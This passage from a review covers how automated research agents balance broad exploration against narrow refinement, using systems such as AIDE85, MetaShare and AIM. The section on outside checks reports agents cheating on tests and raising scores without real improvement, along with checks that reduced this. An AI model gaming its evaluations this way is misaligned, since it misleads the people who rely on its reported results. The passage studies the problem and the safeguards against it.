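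Two simpler remedies did not work. In an early version, the agents split only when progress stalled, but 15 of 25 runs used up their budget before that happened, partly because tiny improvements kept counting as progress. In the later rounds of the main version, half of the new agents were also told to pick a different approach. The agents given this instruction won 81 of 178 rounds, about as many as expected by chance. The instruction may still have produced different ideas, but if so, they did not win more often.

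AIDE85, the final agent from the eight-day run by Srikanth and colleagues, keeps its history but divides its effort among five strategies, such as "conservative", "aggressive rewrite" and "ensemble". UCB1 picks the strategy in 70% of steps. In the rest, the agent picks one at random, weighted towards those with the best scores so far. It then works on the highest-scoring solution produced under that strategy. Every five steps, it also tries to improve the best solution overall with a different strategy. This lets an agent stuck on one line of work change its approach without losing what it has built.

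On all four outside benchmarks, AIDE85 did at least as well as an agent that engineers had developed over two years. It is unclear how much of this came from the broader search, because AIDE85 also uses prompts that are 7 to 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark, so it can try more solutions for the same money. Srikanth and colleagues say they don't know which components matter. One rule, meant to avoid choosing solutions with lucky scores, never changed a choice in the runs they checked. On the weather-forecasting benchmark, all three runs arrived at the same family of changes with nearly identical gains, so the agent can still converge when there are good changes to find.

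*MetaShare* (Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrites an agent's code and records each change with its effect on the score and one of six types, such as prompt, tool or memory changes. Before each rewrite, the system shows the model up to five successful changes and five failures. It selects the best success of each type first, then fills any remaining places by score. If the eight best changes all edited prompts and the ninth added a tool, a plain top-five list would contain only prompt edits, but MetaShare's list would include the tool. Every ten rounds, another language model, which isn't given the task description, checks for neglected types and directs the system to try them.

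Across five types of task, MetaShare matched or beat the final scores of an earlier system, DGM-Hyperagents, and reached its own best agent in 1.7 to 2.9 times fewer rounds. It used 0.6 to 2.4 times as many tokens. The number of rounds means little without the final scores, because an agent that stops improving early also reaches its best result early.

Bhutani and colleagues left the rule of one example per type on in every comparison, so they did not test its effect separately. Removing the check for neglected types lowered accuracy on a coding benchmark from 45% to 30%, but 11 of those 15 points came from one suggestion that led the system to switch to a different language model. The content of the failures also mattered, since accuracy fell from 45% to 38% when the researchers mismatched the failures and their outcomes while keeping the text the same length.

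*AIM* (Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a system developed at Google, makes the choice between exploring and exploiting explicit. A language model sorts all the ideas so far into clusters and ranks both the clusters and the untested ideas in them. It then makes this choice twice for each experiment, once when picking a cluster and once when picking an idea within it. In one logged round, two experiments drew on the top-ranked cluster. One tested a highly ranked idea and scored 0.119, while the other tested an idea ranked fifth of six and scored 0.377, equal to the best result so far.

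On five tasks that involved making programs faster, AIM averaged 67.0%, compared with 65.4% for the best competing system. On five longer tasks, it averaged 55.8% against 50.9%. On one task, the full system scored 90.5%. Removing the clusters and rankings lowered the score to 85.9%. Removing the explicit decisions to explore or exploit lowered it only to 89.2%, a drop about as large as the normal variation between runs. Organising the ideas therefore seems to matter more than telling the model when to explore.

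A person's preferences can also direct the search. In *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built a loop that designs navigation software for a simulated four-legged robot. At four points in each cycle, the loop could query a database of one researcher's views on what is worth studying. They ran 11 lines of research with the database and the same 11 without it.

With the database, the loop explored all four directions the researcher cared about, including adjusting the robot's behaviour after training, which it never tried without the database. It also passed lessons between lines of research, while the loop without the database reached the same diagnosis separately in seven lines. But the loop without the database produced the best trained software, which scored 90.96 out of 100 against 88.48. The loop with the database got the highest score overall, 92.43,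 by adding a filter to software it had already trained. However, the researchers chose the filter's setting from five options using the same tests that produced the score.

Each loop also had a different human operator, so the database may not explain why the loops differed. Even if it does, the experiment shows only that the search changed direction, not that its results were better. A database of one person's taste could also narrow a search, because it reflects only what that person finds interesting.

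Other proposals have less evidence behind them. After their ten-week run, Safdar and Saadeldin suggested requiring a completely new mechanism at regular intervals, even if the agent rates it unlikely to work. They also suggested keeping several competing designs and sometimes combining two ideas that had failed separately. They call these suggestions hypotheses because they come from a single run.

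### Checking the judge

If a judge overlooks good papers in unfamiliar areas, adding a second judge can help, but only if it recognises some of the papers the first one misses. In the earlier example, the judge recognises only one in three useful papers in the good area, which lowers the area's recorded success rate to 5%. If a second judge is equally poor but errs independently, at least one of the two will recognise five in nine of the useful papers, and the recorded rate rises to 8.3%. If both judges miss the same papers, it stays at 5%. Two language models trained on similar text may be closer to missing the same papers. Accepting a paper when either judge approves it also lets in more bad papers. No experiment on research agents appears to have tested whether mixing judges keeps a search broader.

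There is more evidence on outside checks, but most of it concerns false successes. He et al. compare the narrowing in their code-editing loop to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target. An outside check can keep the search from following edits that raise only the loop's own score.

AIM has a language model check whether each program implements its intended idea and whether it has cheated on the test. If the program implements a different idea, AIM rewrites the description so that the right idea gets the credit. On the one task tested, removing this check lowered the score from 90.5% to 87.6%. In the run by Srikanth and colleagues, which used hidden grades, the rate at which the agent raised its score without a real improvement fell from 55% to 32% on a separate set of 38 tests. They did not run a comparison with visible grades, so hiding the grades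 may not have caused the drop.

An outside check can also stop an agent from finishing too early. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes a loop in which the agent cannot approve its own results. In one run, the loop rejected a result that looked finished and made the agent try combinations it had skipped. The agent still kept the original version, so the extra work confirmed the starting point without improving on it. The loop also identified candidates that had the best overall score but failed a separate test on individual regions.

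None of these checks would find useful papers that the judge had wrongly rejected. Someone has to reread a sample of the rejected results to find those. In the example above, about 10.5% of the rejected searches in the good area had found a useful paper. A specialist who rereads the results of 30 of them has a 96% chance of finding at least one such paper. This takes much less work than rereading everything, but the sample has to include areas that the agent rarely searches.

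### When a narrower search does better

Breadth is most valuable when there are many possible directions and few good ones. Choi and colleagues give a formula for this. If G of K directions are good and an agent tries C of them at random, the chance that it tries at least one good direction is

1 − [(K − G) choose C] / [K choose C],

where "n choose C" is the number of ways to pick C items from n. If 20 of 200 directions are good, trying 21 gives a 90% chance of including one. If only one is good, it takes 180.

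The formula assumes that an agent recognises a good direction as soon as it tries it. In the ten-area example, a single search of the good area fails 85% of the time, so an agent that tries every area once usually learns very little. With a fixed budget, trying more directions also means fewer searches of each. An agent with 1,000 searches can search ten areas 100 times each or 200 areas five times each. If each search of an area has a 15% chance of success, five searches will all fail 44% of the time.

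This trade-off may explain the one task on which *Fork-and-Flush* did worse than a single run. The agent had to break 200 encryption puzzles of increasing difficulty. Single runs solved 155 on average, fork-and-flush 145, and the best of four shorter runs 141. Some of the agents' programs ran for up to two days, so splitting the budget may have left too little for the hardest puzzles. Fork-and-flush uses about 54% of its budget on branches it later discards. Taking the best of four independent runs discards 75%, and on three of the 13 tasks this did worse on average than one long run.

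Changing direction can also waste useful work, as the Station experiments by Du and Chung suggest. One agent that Kirgis and colleagues studied tried so many hypotheses that it could not properly test the best one.

On some tasks, a system that keeps improving its best solution does better than one that compares ideas. One of AIM's ten tasks was to choose training data that would make a language model better at following instructions. AdaEvolve, which modifies existing programs without managing ideas separately, scored 82.7%, while AIM scored 61.8%. Choi and colleagues suspect that this task mainly rewards carefully adjusting the details of a single recipe, such as which keywords to filter out and how long the examples should be.

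On other tasks, the search method hardly matters. In one, the systems had to speed up a Fourier transform, a standard calculation in signal processing. All ten configurations tested, including broad and narrow searches, scored between 53.5% and 56.5%.
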